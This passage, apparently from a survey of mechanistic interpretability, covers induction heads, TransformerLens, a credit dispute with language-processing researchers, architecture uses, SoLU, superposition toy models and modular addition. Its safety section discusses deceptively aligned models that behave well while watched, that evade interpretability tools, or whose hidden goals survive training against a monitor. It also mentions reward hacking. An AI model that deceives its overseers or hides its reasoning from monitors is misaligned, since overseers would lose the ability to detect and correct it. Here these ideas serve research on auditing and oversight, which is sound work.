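The second paper appeared with comments from Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum, who had both found induction heads in other models. Neither addressed how much of in-context learning the heads explain. Lieberum commented on a side issue, the shortest text length at which induction heads can form. He thought this depended more on the training data than on the model, and doubted that studying it would help interpretability much.

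The group had also asked for feedback before publication. It thanked 14 people for detailed correspondence about the second paper, including Percy Liang and Sam Bowman, who worked on language processing at universities, and Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors. They were well qualified, but the group had chosen them, and they could not block the paper or insist on changes. In September 2022 Anthropic put the second paper on the preprint server arXiv, which does not peer-review papers either.

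The most serious known error, in the first paper's diagram of composition, came from a bug in a software library. Peer review would probably have missed it, because reviewers rarely run an author's code. A reviewer might, however, have noticed that the second paper places its pattern-matching head in two different layers. The group published a detailed correction of the diagram and credited readers who reported typos and broken links.

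Researchers still distinguish peer-reviewed work from other work. In their overview of the field's methods, Barez and colleagues print citations of formally published research in orange and other citations in green.

### Walkthroughs, exercises and TransformerLens

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* was difficult even for people who knew transformers well. Anthropic published a set of exercises with it, and Neel Nanda produced much more teaching material after he left the company. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he called it "the coolest paper I've ever had the privilege of working on", but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He recorded himself reading the paper aloud for three hours, explaining the hard parts and saying which sections he thought were a waste of time and which results he expected to replicate.

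Nanda discussed the second paper with Charles Frye, of the course provider Full Stack Deep Learning, in the recording *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*. Nanda thought such recordings were far more useful than papers for the effort involved, and encouraged other researchers to make them.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explained the field's vocabulary to newcomers. In it, he wrote that researchers had no clear consensus on the goals of interpretability or on what counts as good evidence. He called the idea of a feature "fuzzy and non-rigorous" and explained it mainly through examples, such as a token being the last one in "Eiffel Tower". Nanda also wrote or co-wrote three of the first four posts that LessWrong lists under its *Transformer Circuits* tag, including the introduction to a list of 200 open problems.

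TransformerLens, the software library Nanda started in 2022, made the 2021 framework easier to apply. The usual code for GPT-2 stores the query, key and value weights of all the heads in a layer in one large matrix. TransformerLens splits them into separate matrices for each head, with names that follow the framework. It can also absorb the fixed parts of layer normalisation into neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested. Users can attach functions to named points in the model to read or change its activations, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Garcon.

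With these tools, a student can calculate the prefix-matching score of every head in a model with a few lines of code. Students at ARENA, a London training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, do a similar exercise before they analyse the induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model.

### The dispute over credit

Much of the new teaching material presented language-model interpretability as if it had begun in 2021, although language-processing researchers had been studying how these models work internally since at least 2016. They had held a workshop on the subject, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020.

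Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, gave the fullest account of the resulting split. Both came from the older community, and Sarah Wiegreffe had taken part in the 2019 debate over attention weights. They wrote that circuits researchers had moved into language "without engaging the existing community which was already pursuing similar objectives". They gave examples of methods and findings that the newcomers had reinvented or rediscovered:

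- By 2019, researchers had linked attention heads in transformers to grammar, both by correlation and by intervening on the heads.
- Researchers had already matched single neurons to sentiment, grammar and particular sequences of tokens, and critics had objected that a large model is more than the sum of such parts.
- Researchers had learned to distrust probes without a proper baseline, because some seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the logit lens a kind of probe with similar weaknesses.

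They also objected to the name. Strictly, "mechanistic" should mean that a researcher has found causes inside the model, but people had come to use it for any study of a model's internals, or for anything the new community produced. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has said he coined the term to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The contrast made sense in vision research but was confusing in language processing, where researchers already used methods much closer to his.

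*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash and includes the newcomers' reply that their detailed mechanistic explanations provided deeper insight. Both accounts were written more than a year after the dispute. An earlier complaint came from within AI safety in early 2023, when a critic on the Alignment Forum argued that safety researchers often renamed old ideas. For example, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written in 2012 about "entangled" representations, a problem that overlaps heavily with polysemantic neurons. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used "superposition" in 2016 for word vectors that combine several meanings. The critic worried that separate vocabularies kept researchers working on the same problem from finding each other's results.

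Some commenters agreed, and one added that causal scrubbing resembled earlier academic work on causal abstraction. Others thought "reinventing" was too strong, or that describing an old problem in a new way can be useful. The critic acknowledged that Anthropic's later paper on superposition discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

The complaint about thin citation applies less to the first transformer paper. Elhage and colleagues included a long section on related work and wrote that most of their mathematics was not new. They also displayed attention patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector it moves, and credited Kobayashi and colleagues with introducing the same method. But they did not review the large literature on BERT, saying they could not do it justice, and referred readers to a survey.

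Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves saw something new in the induction head. Earlier studies had described heads one at a time, but the Anthropic group explained how a pair of heads works together, which excited language-processing researchers too. The criticism that the movement rediscovered older work therefore applies more to its general methods, and to the tutorials that left out the history of those methods, than to the induction head, its best-known result.

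The two communities have since drawn closer. Naomi Saphra and Mor Geva, who led the 2020 study of MLP layers as key-value memories, co-wrote the 2026 survey with Barez and others. The survey traces the field back to neural-network research of the 1980s and 1990s, including work that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks.

### Induction as a test for new architectures

Engineers found a use for induction heads that did not depend on how much of in-context learning the heads explain. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because each token is compared with all the earlier ones. State-space models avoid this by reading one token at a time and updating a fixed-size memory, but early versions were worse at language. Researchers used small artificial tasks to find out what these versions lacked.

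In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (December 2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested models on an induction task. A marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. A two-layer attention model and the team's own design, H3, both scored 100%, while an existing state-space model, S4D, scored about 36%. H3 shifts its keys by one position before combining them with the values, so its memory can store each token together with the one before it. The smeared-key models of Olsson and colleagues used a similar shortcut.

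Albert Gu and Dao used a version of the task for *Mamba* (December 2023), a state-space model that selects what to keep in memory based on each token. They trained it on sequences of 256 tokens, and its accuracy was still perfect on sequences of about a million.

The marker makes these tasks easier than the induction that language models do on ordinary text. Only one token matters, and the model can learn in advance which marker to watch for, so a small memory is enough. To continue a random sequence, a model has to remember all of it.

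A more recent design performs the copying outside the attention heads. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, start from the observation that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training dataset have already appeared in the preceding text, within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. They add a "copy-paste head" next to the model's usual output layer. It compares the current position with every earlier one, as an attention head does, but uses the resulting weights directly as probabilities for the tokens at those positions. If a token appears several times, its weights add up. The final probability of a token $v$ is

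$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the usual output layer. The model sets $\lambda$ at each position and can lower it when nothing in the text is worth copying. In "A B C A", suppose the usual output gives B a probability of 20%, the copy-paste head gives it 90%, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The final probability of B is then 55%.

Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and used repeated sequences of random tokens to look for induction heads. They counted every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. On a 64-token sequence shown twice, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads and ordinary models had 13 to 15. The copy-paste models with full attention also copied better. When the repeated sequence was 1,024 tokens long, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy,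 worse than the 10.8 nats from giving every token the same probability.

With full attention, the new models reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. They were also more accurate on tokens they did not copy, so better copying is not the only reason. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to the copy-paste head's effect on training. The usual output layer discards over 99% of the size of the training signal before it reaches the rest of the model, and the head gives the signal another route. When they blocked that route, most of the benefit disappeared.

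The idea of copying by pointing at earlier text predates induction heads. It goes back to pointer networks, which researchers introduced in 2015 and largely abandoned once transformers became dominant. The 2022 paper's main contribution here was a way to measure which parts of a model do the copying. The result suggests that a model forms fewer induction heads when another part can do their work.

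### Whether language models understand

In February 2023, Elhage and colleagues noted that people were increasingly citing induction heads in discussions of "whether neural networks understand", and mentioned a workshop talk by the philosopher Raphaël Millière. They thought induction heads appealed as a concrete middle ground, a network that "implements an algorithm".

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Induction heads are evidence against one version of this view, that a model only recalls which words went together in its training text. They can continue a random sequence the model has never seen, so they must apply a general rule to whatever tokens they are given.

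But the same test shows that the heads work on nonsense, so this rule does not require any grasp of meaning. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues later found are more relevant to meaning, because models use them to translate words and give synonyms, but they still relate words only to other words. Bender's objection was that a model trained on text alone has no access to the things words refer to, and neither kind of head provides that access.

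## How interpretability was expected to make AI safer

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually read a large model's weights like source code and find harmful behaviour before it did damage. AI safety researchers use the term "theory of impact" for an account of how research would lead to such a benefit. They wrote most of these theories for interpretability between 2019 and 2022, when nobody knew whether the methods would work on large models.

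The earliest detailed account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, in order of importance: auditing models, designing them deliberately, giving them feedback on how they reach their answers, and using them as "microscopes" to learn about the world. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, had discussed the subject at length with Olah but stressed that the account was his own interpretation.

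Two years later, Olah (2021) made the case himself in *Interpretability*, which described the research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. It was part of a call in which Beckstead and Bergal invited proposals for up to $1 million each. Three days after the induction-heads paper came out, Nanda (2022) published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a collection of 19 arguments he had heard. A small discussion group gave its highest rating to the argument that interpretability would speed up other safety research by showing why a model misbehaves. Two arguments about auditing came next. Nanda had written the list in one to three hours and warned readers not to take the ratings seriously. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, posted a second list a month later.

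### Auditing a model before use

Olah compared auditing to a mulligan, a golfer's second try at a bad shot. Developers would inspect a trained model's internals to see what it had learned. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model, change the training and start again.

Developers already test models before release, so an audit is useful only if it finds something the tests miss. Olah argued that testing can reveal the problems developers anticipate and human feedback can probably correct them, but neither helps with problems nobody thinks to test for. Software engineers catch many such problems by reading code, and reverse engineering would let auditors do the same with a neural network.

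His main evidence was the CLIP study. Research on bias tends to focus on a few categories such as race and gender, but the OpenAI team also found neurons related to religion, mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Inspecting neurons had therefore revealed possible sources of bias that a standard test might have missed, though nobody could say how many others remained.

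OpenAI's interpretability team had a test for interpretability tools that it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must work out what changed using only those tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

An audit needs a different kind of result from the ones circuits researchers had produced. Let $D(c)$ mean that part $c$ of a model does something dangerous. Studying one attention head can settle $D(c)$ for that head. An audit has to establish

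$$\forall c\; \neg D(c)$$

which says that no part of the model is dangerous, and the same has to hold for every combination of parts. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, called the first kind of knowledge best-case transparency and the second worst-case transparency. Almost all existing research, including the work on induction heads, was of the first kind.

Polysemantic neurons make a model harder to audit. Olah imagined an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, which is plainly bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the auditor can't tell what the connection does.

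The most thorough critique came from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught interpretability in AI safety courses. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie argued that even a complete list of a model's features would not show whether the model was safe. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises dangerous objects. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking or manipulating people, come from combinations of many harmless-looking features. This objection is strong against checking features one at a time, but weaker against Olah's plan to understand the algorithms that connect them.

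Segerie also doubted that researchers could ever explain enough. Redwood's explanation of induction in a two-layer model recovered 86% of the effect only after several rounds of added detail, and he worried that such results give researchers a false sense of control. The unexplained 14% could matter a great deal. In one of Olah's imagined successes, a model's social reasoning takes up 0.1% of its neurons, so auditors who understood 99% of the neurons could still miss all of it.

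Even a perfect audit might change little. Segerie quoted Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, who pointed out that if an audit finds nothing wrong, the developer could have released the model without it. If it finds a problem, the developer holds the model back, but a less careful company may release a similar one. Shah later thought he had understated the value of auditing, because companies that know a rival audits its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race. Nanda's list includes related benefits, such as giving regulators a standard to enforce. Segerie replied that regulators could base such rules on existing tests of behaviour.

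### Detecting deception

A model might also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it understands it is in training and behaves well so that it can pursue other goals later. Behavioural tests are weak evidence against this, since the model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Its internal computations might still reveal the deception.

Nanda thought this might require much less than a full audit. Researchers could examine random parts of a model and see whether any were involved in deception. Suppose deception used 0.1% of a model's parts and researchers examined 1,000 parts chosen at random. Their chance of seeing at least one of the relevant parts would be

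$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Researchers would also have to recognise what they were looking at, which is probably the harder step. Nanda was hopeful because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts appear to them. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss.

Hubinger was far less hopeful about catching a model that was trying to hide. His tech tree has eight levels, and only the last two deal with such models:

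| Level | What researchers would be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Explain why those parts form during training |
| 3 | Train a model to satisfy their tools without making the tools unreliable |
| 4 | Establish whether a non-deceptive model has a given property anywhere in it |
| 5 | Explain how such properties develop during training |
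| 6 | Reliably train a non-deceptive model to have or lack such a property |
| 7 | Detect deception in a model that is trying to evade detection |
| 8 | Train that deception away |

Hubinger placed circuits research at level 1 and cited the phase change in induction heads as perhaps the most prominent example of progress at level 2. He saw essentially no progress at level 3. He argued that a deceptive model could avoid thinking about deception until something very unusual happened, even without knowing how its activations represent its thoughts.

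Hubinger therefore put his hopes in level 6 and in preventing deception from developing. Developers would look for something a model must do before it can deceive, such as plan far ahead, and train the model not to do it. This works only if deception depends on what they remove. He noted that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so act as if it planned far ahead.

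Segerie used another of Hubinger's arguments against the whole approach. A model may contain no plan to deceive anyone, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might behave well because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and work out how to deceive people only if an opportunity arose, so an earlier inspection would find no such plan.

Segerie preferred simpler methods, such as testing models with varied prompts, building small models designed to deceive, and reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He thought a model would need to write down at least part of any elaborate plan, but acknowledged that models can skip steps or give reasons that aren't their real ones. Hubinger replied that a model doesn't have to write its deception down legibly, and that he considered the alternatives even harder than interpretability.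 Reading a model's written reasoning is less useful the more the model can think without writing.

### Giving feedback during training

Teachers ask students to show their work so that they can correct the method as well as the answer. Olah hoped that interpretability would let developers train models in the same way. One version adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, T$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors in the model's output, $T$ is a tool's score for how objectionable the model's internal reasoning looks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that score. Training then pushes the model towards reasoning that the tool scores as less objectionable.

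The danger is that training lowers $T$ in whatever way is easiest. Suppose a model can represent a bad goal in two ways and the tool detects only one of them. Training can then bring $T$ to zero either by removing the goal or by switching it to the form the tool can't detect. Olah and his co-authors had warned of this when they first proposed the idea. Segerie cited a blunter version, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," from a well-known list of reasons for pessimism about AI.

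Level 3 of Hubinger's tree is about this problem, and he suggested an experiment that uses the eigenvalue test for copying heads. Researchers would train a small model so that every head passes the test, then check whether the heads only copy. Some probably would not, because a head can pass the test and still fail to copy some tokens.

The main disagreement in Nanda's discussion group was over whether to use interpretability tools in training. Nanda wanted to keep them out so that they would stay reliable for a final audit. Others wanted to use them from the start. They argued that a sophisticated deceiver might fool the tools, but that a model would have to pass through an unsophisticated stage first, when training could steer it away from deception. Their argument assumes that the tools reliably catch early deception and that deception isn't already sophisticated when it first appears.

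One compromise on Nanda's list is to inspect a model periodically during training but not train on the results. Developers could stop an unpromising run early and try again at much lower cost. Repeating this many times still selects for models that pass the inspection, some perhaps for the wrong reasons, but much more weakly than millions of small weight updates would.

### Forecasting sudden changes

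The induction-heads paper based its safety argument on the phase change. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that abilities such as adding long numbers sometimes appear abruptly as models train or grow, so dangerous behaviour could too. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Studying one abrupt change closely might teach lessons that apply to others, and might also connect the study of individual circuits with scaling laws.

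To turn this into a forecast, researchers would need to find the mechanism behind a jump, identify an internal sign that comes before it, and look for that sign in new models. Olah's call for proposals set the more ambitious goal of detecting phase changes automatically, without knowing in advance which behaviour might change.

Segerie objected that interpretability hadn't predicted anything. Researchers measured the loss throughout training and could test whether a model continued a repeated random sequence. Those measurements alone would have revealed the jump, and looking at attention heads only explained it afterwards. This objection is largely fair, since Olah first noticed the phase change as a bump in a loss curve. Researchers can now do somewhat better with a formula that Aoyama and colleagues published in 2025, which uses the amount and length of text in each training update to predict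 when induction heads will form. But they derived it from training runs in which the heads had already formed, and it forecasts an ability that everyone knew to expect, while a safety forecast would have to cover abilities that no one has seen.

Olsson and colleagues also connected their work to mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained model runs an optimisation process with an objective its developers didn't choose. Such a process could operate while the model reads its input, without changing its weights. They called in-context learning "an obvious future mechanism" for mesa-optimisation, whether or not models already did it. Olah had given the same reason for studying in-context learning, arguing that if researchers understood how it works, they could either rule out hidden optimisation or warn others about it.

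Induction heads are reassuring because a head that only matches and copies has no objective that could conflict with anyone's. If such heads produced all in-context learning, researchers could rule out mesa-optimisation there. Later studies found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mostly on other heads, which researchers understand less well, so the discovery of induction heads doesn't rule out mesa-optimisation in those models.

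### Editing a model's goals

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using interpretability to change a model's goals directly. He had noticed that many complicated plans for aligning AI worked better the better one's interpretability tools were. With good enough tools, he argued, developers could skip the complicated plans and "just retarget the search". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* lays out the steps:

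1. Find the model's internal concept of whatever its developers want it to aim for, such as human values or the user's intention.
2. Find the general-purpose search process that the model uses to choose its actions.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims for that concept.

The plan's main attraction is that developers would not need to understand the rest of the model. Segerie, who rejected most theories of impact, called this one promising. He pointed to research on controlling a maze-solving network, though he doubted such methods would be reliable against deception.

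The plan assumes that the model has one search process with a goal that developers can swap. Shah thought this would probably be false of the systems that matter. A model may instead have many separate heuristics that together produce sensible behaviour, as language models seemed to in Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was". Shah also preferred plans that, unlike retargeting a search, still partly work with weaker interpretability tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understood the opponent's goals.

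The first step is also difficult. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that even if a model has a concept corresponding to what people care about, that concept could be very fuzzy. A concept of human values that is good enough to predict the next word in a novel might be a poor target for a system that pursues it relentlessly.

### Building a science of neural networks

The broadest hope was that interpretability would change how people build AI. Machine-learning researchers mostly make progress by trying things and keeping what scores best on benchmarks. Olah wanted them to design models deliberately, understanding why each part works. He also expected attitudes to change. By analogy, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if an analysis was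 missing.

In Hubinger's account of the "microscope", developers would train a model to predict data but never let it act. People would study its internals to find out what it had learned, then make decisions themselves. With Google Translate, for example, a microscope would show users all the linguistic knowledge inside the model instead of giving them translations. Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act on their own, and he put most of his hope in other approaches.

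Segerie added that people had learned very little about the world by looking inside networks. The AlphaZero study found human chess concepts in the network but, by his account, no fundamentally new ones, and Go players learn from the moves that programs play rather than from their internals. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, but it doesn't show that better tools would fail.

Olah believed that interpretability could keep up with larger models because of a pattern he saw in vision models. InceptionV1 had clearer features than the older and weaker AlexNet, and he guessed that models use confused concepts when they lack the capacity for better ones. Features might therefore become clearer until models reached roughly human ability, and then become more alien. Neurons in language models soon proved difficult to interpret, which was evidence against a simple version of this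 idea, although sparse autoencoders later recovered many clear features from these models.

Understanding models could also help researchers make them more capable, which worries people who think AI is already advancing too fast. In 2019 Olah accepted this risk. He argued that if deliberate design turned out to beat trial and error, it would speed up progress but also make AI much easier to align. Otherwise, interpretability would do little to speed up progress and would still be useful for auditing.

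Induction heads provide a test of Olah's argument, which requires that the gain in understanding outweigh the acceleration. Researchers used the induction task to find out what early state-space models lacked, then designed H3 to supply it. Segerie listed this kind of result as a harm. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, but he presents it as an answer to people who think interpretability is useless. Both can be right. H3 benefited engineers by making language models more efficient, but it did not make the models noticeably easier to align.

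Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie's method of judging research by its foreseeable uses. He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie answered that this would justify almost any research, and that someone still has to compare the options because people and money are limited. He reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at one ARENA course in June 2023 were on interpretability. One of the organisers replied that these projects were mainly meant to teach engineering. Ngo nevertheless agreed that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on the field.

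The two were partly arguing about different standards. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful*, a post from July 2022, separates tools that let researchers evaluate a whole model from tools that cover only part of it. Partial tools can advance basic science and help researchers learn why a particular model gave a bad answer, but guaranteeing that a model isn't deceptive requires tools that cover the whole model.

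### Later verdicts

Anthropic's leaders have kept the ambitious version of the plan. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can influence the order in which things get built. He wanted interpretability to mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. This is close to the audit Olah had described in 2019, although detecting most problems is less demanding than showing that a model has no dangerous parts.

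Nanda had become more cautious by then. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that superposition and errors in the available tools prevent very confident conclusions, even about models that aren't trying to hide anything. He no longer thought these problems were easier to solve than the problems with testing a model's behaviour. He still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, and thought it would be worth the investment even if it helped only with systems that fall short of superintelligence. He had come to agree with much of what Segerie said about deception, but not with Segerie's conclusion that researchers should mostly work on something else.

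Later in 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering to measurable safety tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that this could combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Interpretability methods take more work than simple baselines and often perform worse on such tasks. If researchers drop all work that doesn't improve a metric, they also lose the chance to understand how models think. The criticism applies most to teams that judge all their work by such metrics. A team that wants to know whether its tools help can hardly avoid comparing them with simpler methods, as Segerie had asked researchers to do.

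Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that sparse autoencoders had made him more optimistic about the field's progress. But he still leaned towards thinking that other methods work better for most practical purposes.

Academic researchers have taken up the same concern. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions or interventions outside the field. By that standard, the induction-heads papers have done more for the design of new architectures than for the safety of any released model.

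Barez and colleagues organised their survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. They think standard safety measures based on behaviour, such as training on human feedback, are not robust to failures like deceptive alignment, and this is still the main reason to look inside a model. But they are unsure whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss. The risks they list include false confidence from partial understanding, misuse by attackers, and effort diverted from other safety work. They recommend using mechanistic methods alongside behavioural ones.

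## Small-model research after attention-only transformers

The kind of audit Olah wanted would have to cover a model's MLP neurons, but in early 2022 researchers understood very few of them. Over the next year, several groups tried the approach that had worked for attention heads, which was to build or choose a model that isolated one question and study that model closely. Their findings matter for safety only if they also hold in larger models.

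### Softmax linear units

If superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, changing a model's design might discourage it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the non-linear step in each MLP layer. Transformers usually apply this step to each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

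Here $x$ lists the inputs to all the neurons at one position, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, at (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to 0.25 in every entry. A feature that uses one neuron keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. This favors giving features their own neurons during training.

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The team fixed this by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

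The extra step can also undo SoLU's effect, because normalisation ignores the overall size of a vector. For example, SoLU shrinks (1, −1, 1, −1) to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation turns this back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that their models were passing overlapping features through in small activations.

To compare the models, team members spent one or two minutes on each neuron reading passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. The team looked at 60 neurons from each model, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily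 be chance.

The team later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones. One member had sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, far more of the weak activations were for unrelated words. Researchers who looked only at the SoLU activations could therefore wrongly believe they understood a whole layer.

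SoLU gave the group its first real view of what MLP layers do. In early layers, neurons often combined tokens into words or distinguished different meanings of the same token, with separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. One neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Neurons in late layers turned words back into tokens. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers".

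Performance had fallen when SoLU suppressed overlapping features and recovered when normalisation let them back in. The group considered this circumstantial evidence for superposition.

### Toy models of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so nobody can check directly whether it has more features than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

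$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of learned constants. The team varied two properties of the features. A feature's sparsity $S$ is the probability that it is absent, with a value of zero. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. A feature's importance $I_i$ determines how much errors in it count:

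$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without ReLU, the network represents the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always present, but as features become sparser, it starts to represent more of them than it has dimensions.

A network with two features and one dimension shows why. Let $W = (1, -1)$, so the two features point in opposite directions. The network compresses the input (0.8, 0) to 0.8 and expands it to (0.8, −0.8), which ReLU corrects to (0.8, 0). If both features are present, as in (0.8, 0.5), the compressed value is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is badly wrong. But if each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present only 0.25% of the time, so representing the second feature is usually worth the occasional error.

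With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, and two dimensions, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the vectors have length 1 and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the outputs before ReLU and the constants are the cosines of the angles:

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

ReLU removes the two negative values. The network learns slightly negative constants that reduce the two false signals of 0.31, and slightly longer vectors that make up for the constants' effect on the true signal.

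The team also calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.65 = 2.5, so each feature gets 0.4 of a dimension. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features clustered around fractions that correspond to particular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/3 for triangles. The changes between shapes can be abrupt. When the team made one of the pentagon's features rare enough, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the fifth.

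Networks can also compute with overlapping features. The team trained one to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The usual method needs two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When features were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, though only approximately. Some neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others, much like neurons in language models.

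Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of the work before publication. Their results suggest that superposition itself is more robust than the details. Redwood found that the activation function strongly affected when superposition appeared. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found a solution the team had missed, in which both features point the same way.

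Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of real networks, but they expected superposition to occur in them. The experiments show that superposition can occur and why it would lower the loss, but not how much of it a language model has.

Researchers could also test methods for separating features on the toy data, because they knew which features it contained. In Conjecture's early experiments, a sparse autoencoder recovered the features of an artificial dataset almost exactly, but a first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

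### Addition on a circle

After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda studied a small one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. He published early results with Tom Lieberum in 2022, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account. The model had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, so the answer is 7.

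The team trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them but failed on the other pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda found that the trained model adds numbers $a$ and $b$ by adding angles:

1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ in the same way. The frequency is $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the model mainly uses five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
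2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\alpha$ is the angle for $a$ and $\beta$ the angle for $b$, the cosine is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights calculate $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ with a similar identity.
4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

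All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer. If they had equal weight, then for 100 + 20 the right answer, 7, would score 5, and 8 would score −1.97. A single frequency would not separate the answers well, because the best wrong answer would score only 0.002 less than the right one.

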